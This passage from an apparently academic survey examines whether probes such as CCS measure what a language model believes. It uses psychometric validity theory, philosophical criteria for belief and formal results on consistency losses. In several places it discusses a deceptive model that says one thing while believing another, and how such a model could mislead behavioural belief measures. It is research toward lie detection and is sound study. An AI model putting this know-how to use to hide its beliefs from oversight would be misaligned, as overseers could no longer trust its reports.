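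He then distinguishes six aspects of the judgment. The content aspect concerns whether the statements represent the whole range of things a model might believe. For the substantive aspect, researchers would need evidence that the model evaluates the statements while it reads them. For the external aspect, they would compare the probe with other measures of belief and with measures of different things, often in a table called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The generalizability aspect concerns whether the interpretation of the scores holds for other tasks, settings and groups. The consequential aspect concerns what happens when people act on the scores.

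The remaining aspect, the structural one, is that the method of scoring should match the structure of the construct. CCS is weak here because its final score doesn't distinguish indecision from contradiction. The score is the average of two estimates for "Yes", p₊ and 1 − p₋. If p₊ and p₋ are both 0.5, the average is 0.5, and the model seems undecided. If both are 0.9, the average of 0.9 and 0.1 is again 0.5, although the probe has assigned both "Yes" and "No" a 0.9 probability of being true.

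Messick calls validity an evolving property and validation a continuing process with no natural end, because a score's meaning may change with each new group or setting. Critics also think he put too much into one concept. Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that it combines two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for using it. Messick himself partly separates the two, since he counts bad consequences against a test only if they come from a flaw in the measurement. Suppose a company withdraws a model because a probe indicates that the model disbelieves its own answers. Under Messick's rule, the company's loss counts against the probe only if the result came from a measurement flaw, such as the probe having responded to odd wording instead of disbelief.

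### Kane: an argument with stated steps

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, gives the judgment a more definite form. Test developers write out every inference that leads from the responses to their conclusion, along with its assumptions, and then check each one. Suppose that CCS gives a score of 0.9 to the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, in a set of quiz questions. A developer concludes that the model believes the claim and will still believe it when it advises a patient. This conclusion takes four steps:

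1. From activation to score. The developer must have read a suitable layer and token, and must know which end of the direction means "true". CCS leaves the second point open, and a mistake about it would turn 0.9 into 0.1.
2. From score to a stable property. Other wordings of the claim and other random starts of the search must give about the same score. A steady average accuracy does not establish this, because a probe can be right equally often with two wordings and still contradict itself about individual claims.
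3. From the stable property to belief. The score must be high because the model takes the claim to be true, and not, for instance, because people often write it.
4. From belief here to belief elsewhere. What holds for short quiz questions must also hold in a long medical conversation, where the model may have reasons to say something else.

Someone who is 90% sure of each of the four steps, given the ones before it, should be only about 66% sure of the conclusion. The steps also need different evidence. The transfer of CCS from product reviews to other kinds of questions gives some support to the fourth step but much less to the third, because a feature other than belief could transfer just as well.

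Under Kane's approach, researchers need to support only the steps their claim depends on. A researcher who claims only that a score separates sentences annotators call true from those they call false, in one model and on one kind of text, can leave out the last two steps. Existing evidence could be enough to make that claim valid. Kane regards an interpretation as invalid if it is poorly defined or depends on doubtful inferences, and interpreting the score as a measure of "belief" currently has both problems.

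The method can't guarantee that the list of steps is complete. Messick points to Kane's example of a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Kane examined seven assumptions but did not ask whether strength in some algebra skills should make up for weakness in others. A developer who wrote out the four steps above could likewise overlook the averaging in CCS.

### Borsboom: the attribute must exist and cause the scores

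Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, argue that all this confuses validity with the process of testing for it. They propose that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores.

Correlating with an attribute is not enough to make a test a valid measure of it. Borsboom's thesis gives the example of a thunderstorm, where the loudness of the thunder may correlate perfectly with the intensity of the lightning. A device that records the thunder still does not measure the lightning, because both result from the same electrical discharge. Something similar could happen inside a language model. If a claim is common in the training text, the model may believe it and may also treat it as likely text. A probe that read only the likelihood would then agree with the model's beliefs, perhaps very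 closely, without measuring them.

In the thesis, Borsboom also argues against the idea that validity belongs to interpretations. He invents a "number test" whose only instruction is to write down a number between 70 and 130. He interprets its scores as measuring no psychological attribute. That interpretation is well supported, but nobody would call the test valid.

Under the two conditions, no belief probe can be valid if language models have no beliefs, however well it predicts. If they do have beliefs, a probe may be valid even when other factors strongly affect its scores. In Klein's example of a mixed score, B + 0.5L, both belief (B) and likelihood (L) cause the score. Borsboom accepts that the attribute being measured need not be the only cause, and he holds that validity does not come in degrees. He treats how well a test measures as a separate question, although he also describes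 a good test as a gateway that blocks the influence of many other attributes. Someone who wants to act on a probe's scores also needs to know how well it measures belief.

Borsboom and colleagues conclude that validation should study the processes by which an attribute affects test scores, rather than how the attribute relates to other attributes. This approach suits language models better than people because researchers can access a model's activations. But an experiment that changes activations along a direction shows whether they affect the model's answers, while Borsboom's second condition concerns whether belief affects those activations.

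### What takes the place of the person

When psychologists calculate a correlation, they usually compare many people who have answered the same items. A typical probing study has one model and hundreds of statements. Each statement gets a score, and the AUROC compares statements with one another in the way that a psychologist compares people. Other arrangements are possible, and each supports a different conclusion:

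| What the study compares | Items | Instrument | Possible conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements, in one model | Different wordings of a statement | One direction at one layer and token | The model believes this claim more than that one |
| Models | Statements | A procedure for fitting a probe to each model | This model believes more of these claims than that one |
| Occasions, for one statement in one model | Different wordings of the statement | A direction that stays fixed | The model has changed its mind |

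In the first arrangement, a study with 400 statements has a large sample of statements but only one model, so it can't support a claim about language models in general.

Comparing models brings other difficulties. Two models usually have different activations, so researchers can't apply one direction to both and must fit a probe to each and compare the results. Differences in model size can also make probes seem to agree. If two belief probes both worked better in larger models, their results would correlate across models even if they measured different things. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes a similar problem with the statistical methods psychologists use to find a few underlying abilities behind many test scores. Applied to language models, these methods tend to find an "ability" that mostly reflects the number of parameters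 (the adjustable numbers in a model), which has no equivalent in human populations. Kearns proposes a method that includes size explicitly and fits the data better.

The third arrangement is the one that matters for a model that might change its beliefs, and evidence from the first does not carry over to it. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden explain why in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, using Einstein as an example. Intelligence tests show that differences in intelligence between people go with differences in their scores. It doesn't follow that something called intelligence produced Einstein's answers, or that his scores would have changed over time the way they differ from other people's. With height, a change within one person does have the same effect as a difference between two people, so Einstein in platform shoes could reach the same shelf as a taller man. For psychological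 attributes, researchers would have to show this equivalence separately.

Suppose a probe tracks how familiar a claim is, and the model believes the familiar claims. Three claims that the model believes score 3, 4 and 5, and three that it rejects score 0, 1 and 2, so the probe's AUROC is a perfect 1. The model then reads convincing evidence against the claim that scored 5 and stops believing it. The claim is as familiar as before, so it still scores 5.

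In their study of role-playing models, Sturgeon and colleagues based their scale on the difference between average true and false statements, then found that scores for the same claims rose by 0.05 after training. That rise is a small change in belief only if changes over time appear on the scale in the same way as differences between statements.

Borsboom and colleagues consider the matching assumption untestable in people, because researchers would have to question the same person many times and erase their memory in between. Researchers can easily do this with a language model by restarting it from an identical state. The same text then produces the same activations, so they have to vary the wording or the context to learn anything. In this respect, probes could meet a stricter standard than human tests.

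Psychologists disagree about whether evidence about differences between people can ever be enough to validate a measure. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) describes Weinberger's view that an unobserved variable is a cause only if it is a cause within the individual. If Weinberger is right, even a claim about differences between statements needs evidence that the probe's score changes with the model's belief about a single statement.

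### Whether these accounts suit language models

Tests designed for people often fail on models. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 13 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, treating each model as one respondent. For most models, rewording the questions changed the answers no more than it did for 150 human participants. But reversing the order of the answer options, which should make little difference, had a large effect. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

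The tests correlated with one another roughly as theory predicts, so models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores. But when Jung and colleagues had the models write reference letters for men and women and recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, the models with higher scores tended to show less sexism and racism. The sample is small, and 11 of the 13 models come from three families (Gemma, Llama and Qwen), so the exact correlations deserve little weight. Still, test scores can evidently correlate with one another as expected and fail to predict behaviour, so comparing a belief probe only with other probes may not be enough to validate it.

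These results count against the questionnaires more than against the theory of validity, since Jung and colleagues used that theory to discover the problem. Messick expected that a score might not mean the same thing in a new population. He also allowed scores to describe things other than people, including works of art and institutions, so his account does not exclude language models.

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) questions whether models have attributes such as reasoning at all, and compares the accounts of validity as foundations for testing such abilities. He rejects Borsboom's account because it assumes too much, since it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Messick's and Kane's accounts assume less,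 but he thinks they give little help in working out what "reasoning" means. He therefore prefers Cronbach and Meehl's network, and would start from an established theory of human abilities and revise it where models turn out to differ.

Freiesleben considers three replies on Borsboom's behalf. Defenders could point to research that finds mechanisms inside models, but he answers that this research has mostly explained narrow tasks, such as recalling the location of Paris or adding numbers, and not complex abilities. They could accept that models have no such attributes and stop claiming to measure them, but he finds this too restrictive, because talk of abilities helps people predict what models do. Or they could equate an ability with the behaviour itself, which would remove the hidden cause and make their account much like Cronbach and Meehl's.

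Borsboom's complaint that networks are too loose to pick out a single attribute also has an answer. Freiesleben suggests that the problem may be that psychologists have only been able to build sparse networks, since it is hard to give the same people dozens of tests. Researchers can give a language model thousands of tests, so they may be able to build denser networks.

Some newer evidence supports looking for psychological structure inside models. Hsu, Chou and Chen, in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, gave 14 models the answers of 272 real people to one questionnaire and had them predict the same people's answers to six others. The models reproduced the human correlations between questionnaires but exaggerated them. The arrangement of directions in the activations matched these correlations in the larger models trained to follow instructions, but not in models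 trained only to predict text. The finding does not establish that the models have these attributes themselves, because they were imitating the 272 people, and a model can represent how anxiety relates to other traits in people without being anxious.

Freiesleben's argument concerns tests that score a model's outputs, and it is weaker against probes. Whether a model believes one claim is a narrow question, closer to the location of Paris than to reasoning in general, and the activations where researchers look for the answer certainly exist. His compromise would also suit probes less well. Someone who wants to predict a model's answers can treat "reasoning" as a useful summary of its behaviour. But researchers want belief probes for cases in which a model says one thing and takes another to be true, and such cases are possible only if belief is something in the model that can differ from its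 answers. A nomological network can help test for such a state, but users of these probes still need Borsboom's first condition, that the attribute being measured exists.

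## What would count as a belief in a language model

To check Borsboom's first condition, that beliefs exist in a language model, researchers first have to say what such a belief would be. Several philosophers and computer scientists have proposed criteria, while some critics think nothing in a language model could count as a belief.

### The case against beliefs in models

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, respond to two of these critics. Bender and colleagues (2021) argued that a language model is a "stochastic parrot" that stitches words together by their statistics and has no model of the world. Shanahan (2022) argued that a model only works out which words are likely to come next, so its internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth. He allows that a model contains knowledge, but only in the way an encyclopedia does, and someone who says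 Wikipedia "knew" where Burundi is doesn't mean it literally.

Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means of reaching it. An investor may care only about profit and still need beliefs about which firms will do well. Similarly, training rewards a model for predicting words, but telling true sentences from false ones may help it do so. Levinstein and Herrmann add in their 2024 paper on standards for belief that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans track the truth in at least some domains.

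This reply defeats the argument that language models can't have beliefs because they only predict text, but it doesn't establish that they have any. Levinstein and Herrmann point to evolutionary models in which forming beliefs brings no advantage, and they conclude that the question is largely empirical. They also leave part of the objection unanswered, since a language model might track something that usually correlates with truth, but in a form too unlike a representation of the world to be true or false itself.

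### Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria

To make the question testable, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. They see little point in saying that a model has beliefs if none of its states meets the criteria well.

Accuracy means that the state mostly matches the facts on questions where the model should know the answer. It is required because true beliefs ought to explain part of a model's success. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to the philosopher Donald Davidson's principle of charity. Someone interpreting a speaker of an unknown language has to assume that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, before attributing mistakes about monetary policy to them. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring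 only reasonable beliefs, but it is hard to say which falsehoods would be reasonable for a model trained on most of the internet. Accuracy alone is not enough because researchers can test it only on settled claims, where truth correlates with other properties, as it does in labelled training data.

Coherence means that the state respects logic and does not change when someone rewords a sentence. A method that works for "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also work for the two joined by "and". Theories of rational belief generally require coherence. It also matters in practice because if "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" got very different scores, we would not know what the model believed. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true, but many properties other than truth are also coherent, such as being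 true in some fictional world.

Uniformity means that the same decoding method works for every subject. If a high score meant "true" for cities and "false" for numbers, that would count as two codes, even if both used the same line through the activations. This criterion is mostly practical, because researchers want to test a probe on questions they can answer and then apply it to ones they can't. But a direction that tracked how common a sentence's words are could be equally uniform. A model could also track truth with different codes for different subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would in some sense have beliefs, though no single representation of them.

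Use means that the model relies on the state, as one would expect of a belief, when it produces text. Suppose a model must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day, and it chooses the umbrella. If researchers then pushed its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and it chose the newspaper, that would be evidence that the model was using the state as a belief. Use alone is not enough, because models also use states that are not beliefs, such as whether a noun is plural. The right kind of use is also difficult to recognise, because true beliefs help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two will say different things.

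Meeting all four criteria might still not be enough, since a state that tracked what a well-informed person would say could meet them too.

### Harding's criteria and the "Trilemma" list

Levinstein and Herrmann give an example of how a probe can read something accurately without reading a belief. If your uncle's stock tips are always wrong, you can make good forecasts by reversing them. Your forecasts depend entirely on his advice, but they are not his views, and he buys stocks according to his own. Similarly, a probe trained with labels can use a model's activations to produce accurate answers that are not the model's beliefs.

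Levinstein and Herrmann take their diagnosis from Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, who gives three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property. To test this, researchers look for a probe that predicts the property well.
- Use: the model uses that information for its task. To test this, they alter an activation so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about the property, while probes for other properties give the same results as before. The model's output should get worse.
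- Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong about the property. To test this, they alter an activation so that the probes move closer to the correct value. If the output improves, the original activation misrepresented the input.

The uncle's tips meet the information criterion but not the use criterion, because he doesn't act on the reversed version. Harding illustrates misrepresentation with the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". If a model wrongly judges it ungrammatical because it treats "waltzes" as a verb, changing the internal state from "verb" to "noun" should correct the judgment. The equivalent test for belief would be to change the state for the claim about cracking knuckles from "true" to "false" and see whether the model stops repeating the misconception.

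Researchers disagree about whether misrepresentation needs a criterion of its own. Herrmann and Levinstein think it is redundant, since anything that represents truth can assign the wrong truth value. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also leaves it out, and objects that Harding's criteria apply only relative to a particular task, which makes the resulting claims less general. This matters for belief because a belief about where Paris is should be available for both a quiz and travel advice. But a belief probe is most useful when the model is wrong, which is a good reason to keep the misrepresentation criterion when validating one. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long tradition that holds that states represent things by carrying information about them, as smoke does about fire. In the philosopher Fred Dretske's version, a state can carry the information that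 something is so only if it is so, which means that information in this sense would never be false.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, combine earlier proposals into five criteria for probes. The table shows how the three lists compare:

| Requirement | Herrmann and Levinstein | Harding | Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores match known answers | accuracy | information | correlation |
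| Scores respect logic | coherence | none | proposed as future work |
| The probe works on other subjects | uniformity | none | generalization |
| Changing the state changes the output | use | use | manipulation |
| The change leaves unrelated things alone | none | part of the test for use | locality |
| The state can be wrong | redundant | misrepresentation | none |
| No verdict where there is nothing to believe | suggested in a footnote | none | selectivity |

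Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad match both selectivity and locality to Harding's misrepresentation criterion, but the fit is poor. Even if a probe labels a meaningless sentence neither true nor false, that does not show that the model can be wrong about a meaningful one.

### The criteria as a network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl would want these criteria as explicit predictions that could fail. Write b(P) for the degree, from 0 to 1, to which a model believes a claim P. Belief should then have at least these relations to other things:

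| Relation | Prediction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | b(not P) = 1 − b(P) | If "Paris is in France" has 0.9, "Paris is not in France" has 0.1. |
| Paraphrase | Sentences with the same meaning have the same b. | "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" |
| Inference | b(P and Q) is at most the smaller of b(P) and b(Q), and at least b(P) + b(Q) − 1. | If P has 0.9 and Q has 0.8, "P and Q" has between 0.7 and 0.8. |
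| Answers | An honest model affirms P when b(P) is high. A model that wants to deceive denies it. | A model that believes it is raining says so, unless it wants you to get wet. |
| Choices | A model that wants points accepts a bet on P if its expected gain is positive. | For a bet that wins two points or loses one, it accepts if b(P) is above 1/3. |

The threshold in the last row comes from the expected gain, 2b − (1 − b), which is positive when b is greater than 1/3. No real system will satisfy all these equations exactly, and people don't either, so a system should be judged by how large its deviations are.

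The first three predictions relate scores only to other scores, so a direction unrelated to belief could satisfy them. The last two relate scores to the model's behavior, but they require an assumption about the model's goal. If a model's score for P is high and it denies P, the probe may be wrong, or the model may have a goal other than answering honestly. Researchers therefore need situations in which they know the model's goal independently of the probe.

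The network also leaves out how beliefs should change over time. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that some beliefs should survive new information within a conversation, but they do not make this a criterion. They also do not expect a model's beliefs to stay the same while training changes its weights.

### Why a perfect belief probe would make mistakes

Suppose a model believes the right answer to 80 of 100 yes-no questions and the wrong answer to the other 20. A perfect belief probe would reproduce all 100 beliefs, errors included, so its accuracy on the questions would be 80%. A probe with 90% accuracy would have to be right on at least ten questions where the model's belief is wrong, so it would be measuring something other than belief.

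Random error could not explain why a belief probe is 90% accurate when the model's beliefs are only 80% accurate. If the probe reported those beliefs but flipped each verdict with probability e, its expected accuracy would be 0.8(1 − e) + 0.2e, or 0.8 − 0.6e, which is 74% when e is 10%. To exceed 80% reliably, the probe must use information that the model has not turned into belief.

Scoring exactly 80% would not validate the probe either. Its 20 errors might all fall on questions that the model gets right, so that it agreed with the model's beliefs on only 60 of the 100 questions. A perfect belief probe would score zero on the 20 questions that the model gets wrong. Probes trained with labels learn to avoid the errors that a belief probe should make on those questions. Label-free training does not teach this, but researchers who choose among label-free methods by accuracy favor methods with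 the same fault.

Nobody knows how accurate a model's beliefs are. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example of "The city of Bissau is in Congo". A map shows that this is false, but not whether the model considers it false or ever learned about Bissau. This also makes it hard to interpret probes that outperform the model's own answers, as the labelled probes in *Inside-Out* did. The model may have correct beliefs that its answers don't express, or the probe may be more accurate than the model's beliefs.

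*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a particularly large gap of this kind. It compares labelled probes with models' own confidence on the half of the questions each model was most confident about. On TruthfulQA, the collection of popular misconceptions, 39% of these confident answers were wrong. The probes had a higher AUROC than the models' confidence, by a median of 0.18 for one type of probe and 0.30 for another. If the models believed their confident wrong answers, the probes did well partly because they failed to measure belief.

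Herrmann and Levinstein largely avoid the problem by requiring accuracy only where the model should have true beliefs. A probe that measured belief perfectly would then score close to 100%, so a low score counts against the probe. But on such questions the model's beliefs nearly always match the truth, so a high score can't show whether the probe measures belief or truth. They describe true beliefs as a starting point and hope to extend the method to systematic errors.

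### Three hard cases

A sensible model would have a degree of belief of 0.5 that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, and 0.5 that it is odd. CCS can't be relied on to recover these values, because its confidence loss rewards extreme scores. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, changing the two probabilities from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01 lowers the loss from 0.16 to 0.0001, whatever the model's own uncertainty. They suggest testing probes on chances instead. If the prompt describes an urn with six yellow and four purple balls, the claim that a randomly drawn ball is purple should score 0.4.

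Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad would put such claims in a third category. They count a claim as true for a model if what the model has learned gives it enough support, false if its negation has enough support, and "neither" otherwise. With both thresholds at 0.8, for example, the claim about the stars would be "neither". They trained labelled probes on 16 models using true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Two-way probes often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false, even with an added procedure that allowed the probes to abstain. A three-way probe did much better.

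Statements about invented names are an imperfect stand-in for statements on which a model has no view. A probe could detect them because the names are unfamiliar, which would not help with the stars, where every word is familiar. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the directions for "true" and "false" are not opposites, and concluded that truth does not lie on a single axis. This result may come partly from their method, which separates each category from the other two. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 1). True and false are then opposites on the horizontal axis. But the direction that separates true statements from the rest with the widest margin is (1, −1), which is at right angles to the corresponding direction for false statements, (−1, −1).

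If we set accuracy aside, the four criteria clearly determine whether a model believes a shared misconception. For example, a model believes that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis if the relevant state is high for that claim, low for its negation, and guides what the model says when its goal is to give good advice. But a state representing what most people think would also be high for that claim. To tell the two states apart, researchers need claims on which the model disagrees with most people.

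The third case is a belief that belongs to a character. When a model plays a Victorian physicist, the claim that an aether carries light may fit everything else it says and guide its answers, so the claim could meet both the coherence and use criteria within the role. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that changing the context easily changes a model's beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. The definition must therefore specify whether a belief is the model's or the character's. One option is to count a belief as the model's own only if it also guides answers outside the role. With a similar aim, Sturgeon and colleagues adopt a working definition of "belief" as shorthand for a combination of truth-probe scores, how often the model defends a claim under challenge, and whether it reasons from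 the claim in other questions.

### Belief as a hidden variable behind the answers

Some philosophers think a system can have a belief without having any particular internal state. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* adopts Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps to predict its behaviour. The paper contrasts this with the view that believing a claim requires an internal structure that reflects it, such as a sentence in a language of thought.

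Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the behavioural view on nine models. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case, they asked every model three questions about how likely the event was and 13 that required a decision, such as whether to accept a bet at given odds or whether to vote to eliminate the player.

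Their statistical model assumes that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For each decision, the chance that the model says yes depends on z:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z)

The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The constant α shifts the value of z above which yes is more likely than no, and a larger β makes the change from no to yes sharper. With α = 1.39 and β = 2, the chance of a yes is 20% when z is 0.2, 50% when z is 1/3, and 80% when z is 0.5. A model that behaved this way would roughly follow the rule for the two-to-one bet. Psychologists use the same kind of formula to relate people's ability to their test answers.

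Smolin and Wilder inferred a hidden number, z, from a model's probability judgments and used it to predict the model's decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Predictions for weaker models were much worse. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions, which is evidence that one is enough. In the best models, the model's stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all its other answers combined.

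They also tested whether a belief belongs to the model or to a single conversation. They had two models write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability after each. About half the variation in answers to a given case came from which line of reasoning the model had followed. A probe applied before the model has reasoned about a claim may therefore measure a different belief from the one that guides the final answer.

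These results are good evidence that capable models behave coherently, at least in one-off decisions of this kind. They are less useful for detecting dishonesty, because Smolin and Wilder set the scale of z by the probabilities a model states. If a model had worked out who the werewolf was but consistently answered all 16 questions as though it had not, z would measure the belief it was pretending to have. The method could still help validate a probe when the model has no reason to deceive, since the probe's scores should then agree with z.

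### How firmly a model holds a belief

Two beliefs can be equally strong while one is much easier to dislodge. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a model that supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. The paper draws on the Lockean thesis from philosophy, which holds that believing a claim means giving it a high enough probability. It also draws on the Humean thesis, which adds that the probability must stay high enough when one assumes any other claim that one doesn't disbelieve.

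Under a strict version of the Humean thesis, a single exception would disqualify a belief, so Dies and colleagues measured the proportion of assumptions under which the belief's probability stays above the threshold. If it does so under 150 of 200 assumptions, the belief's stability is 0.75. They used the three-way probe of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad on 12 models, and treated its outputs of true, false and neither as belief, disbelief and suspended belief. To estimate the probability of P on the assumption of x, they trained another probe on labelled sentences of the form "Given x, P."

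The scores almost never satisfied the relevant laws of probability, but they were usually close. The typical adjustment needed to satisfy them exactly was 1.5 percentage points per probability for statements about cities and 6.2 for word definitions. A belief's strength explained less than half of the variation in its stability, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

Dies and colleagues then paired beliefs of similar strength and challenged the model on each one three times. The model's confidence in its original answer changed more, on average, for the less stable beliefs in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the effect was clearly distinguishable from zero in only 11. This modestly supports one link in the network, between the structure of a model's beliefs and its answers. A stable belief can still be false, and the measure also depends on the probe, because it counts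 as a belief whatever the probe classifies as true. If the probe responded to familiar wording, the study would have measured the stability of familiar wording instead of belief.

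## Whether logical consistency singles out belief

The consistency that CCS looks for is only a small part of coherence, but Burns and colleagues hoped that it would be enough to find what a model takes to be true. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's beliefs are consistent under negation, so the more it believes a claim, the less it believes the claim's negation.
2. Few other features in a model are consistent in this way.
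3. A direction with this consistency therefore probably measures belief.

Some researchers, such as Sadiekh and colleagues, still treat the probability that a CCS probe gives a sentence as the model's internal estimate of whether the sentence is true.

A model's beliefs are probably consistent enough for CCS to use consistency in searching for them. Keeping thousands of beliefs in line with all the laws of probability can take an impractical amount of computation, but CCS only requires that a model not accept both answers to the same question. Dies and colleagues found that their labelled probes usually came close to satisfying much stricter laws. However, consistency only lets researchers rule out inconsistent directions. Before they accept a consistent direction as belief, they need to know how many other consistent features the model has. If a model has one belief feature and k other consistent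 features, and a search is equally likely to find any of them, it finds belief with probability 1/(k + 1), or one in three when k is 2.

### Any yes/no feature can be perfectly consistent

Farquhar and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, proved that the CCS loss allows a vast number of rivals. Their first theorem concerns any feature that sorts questions into two groups, however pointless. Let h be 1 if a question begins with "Are" and 0 if it doesn't. Now imagine a probe that gives the "Yes" text of each question the probability h and the "No" text the probability 1 − h:

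| Question | Right answer | h | p₊ | p₋ | Loss | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is Paris in Spain? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is 22 + 59 equal to 81? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Are cats reptiles? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The probe gets half the questions right, which is no better than guessing, and its loss is perfect. The proof for any other feature consists of putting h and 1 − h into the formulas:

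- consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0
- confidence loss = [the smaller of h and 1 − h]² = 0, because one of the two is always 0
- verdict = [h + (1 − (1 − h))]/2 = h

Both parts of the loss are squares, so the loss cannot fall below zero. Four yes-or-no questions have 2⁴ = 16 possible answer patterns, and all 16 can achieve zero loss. Only one of these patterns is fully correct, and one other is its exact opposite. For 400 questions, the number of patterns is 2⁴⁰⁰, which has 121 digits.

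Consistency does exclude some features. A probe that detected only the word "Are" would give both texts of a pair the same probability, so its loss would be 2 for questions with "Are" and 1 for the others. The probe in the table responds to the combination of question and answer word, giving a high probability to "Are" with "Yes" and to "Is" with "No". Truth also depends on the combination of question and answer, since "Yes" is true after some questions and false after others.

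The second theorem extends the result to probes that are not perfectly confident. For any probe and any list of verdicts, there is another probe that gives those verdicts and has exactly the same CCS loss. Wherever the first probe disagrees with the list, the new one replaces both of its probabilities, p, with 1 − p. For example, 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" become 0.1 and 0.8, and the averaged estimate for "Yes" falls from 0.85 to 0.15. The sum of the two probabilities still differs from one by 0.1, and the corrected confidence loss doesn't change because it treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. With the original confidence loss, swapping the two probabilities would also reverse the verdict without changing the loss.

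### What the theorems leave open

The theorems treat a probe as a list of probabilities, one for each text. A real CCS probe must compute these probabilities from activations, using one weight per activation and a bias. Farquhar and colleagues say they do not prove that such a probe can express every feature, or that training would find it.

The restriction to linear probes may hardly matter for the questions used in training. GPT-J has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so a linear probe has 4,096 weights. A training set of 600 questions gives 1,200 texts, and a probe with that many weights can usually give them almost any pattern of scores. It could therefore reach a very low loss on nearly any division of the questions into two groups, even one decided by coin tosses. A probe fitted to coin tosses would be useless on new questions, however. A feature can carry over to new questions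 only if the model's activations encode it, which limits the rivals to features the model computes.

Nobody has proved that belief is the only logically consistent feature, or the one that training favours. Farquhar and colleagues argue that what a probe learns depends on which feature is most prominent, which can vary with the prompt, the model and the training procedure. In their experiments, linear probes learned some features other than truth, such as an opinion stated in the prompt. The logic behind the loss therefore does little to show whether CCS finds belief, which is an empirical question.

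### The rotation problem in factor analysis

Psychologists have long known of a similar problem in factor analysis, which explains the correlations among tests by a few unobserved factors, such as verbal ability. Each test has a loading on each factor, a number that measures how strongly the factor affects the test. If the factors are uncorrelated, the predicted correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on each factor, summed over the factors.

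Suppose a vocabulary test has loadings of 0.5 and 0 on two factors, and an arithmetic test has loadings of 0.5 and 0.5. The predicted correlation between the tests is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.25. A psychologist might call the factors general ability and skill with numbers. Turning both axes by about 37 degrees changes the loadings to 0.4 and 0.3 for vocabulary and 0.1 and 0.7 for arithmetic. The predicted correlation is still 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25, but both tests depend on both factors, and "general ability" no longer describes either factor. Every other angle fits the correlation equally well. Psychologists therefore choose a rotation by convention, such as the one in which each test depends on as few factors as possible, or look for evidence outside the correlations.

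Similarly, two CCS probes can have equal losses but different meanings, and fitting the same criterion better will not show which one measures belief. But the CCS loss determines even less than the correlations do. Rotating the axes does not change the plane they lie in, so the correlations still determine what the two factors jointly explain, whereas the CCS loss alone can be equally low for any division of the questions. Farquhar and colleagues draw a related comparison with a 2019 result by Locatello and colleagues on "disentangled" representations, in which each number tracks a separate property of the input, such as an object's colour. That result suggests that such representations cannot be identified without supervision.

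### Consistent without accuracy, accurate without consistency

Researchers have found inaccurate probes with a low loss and accurate probes with a high loss, which should not happen if consistency identified truth.

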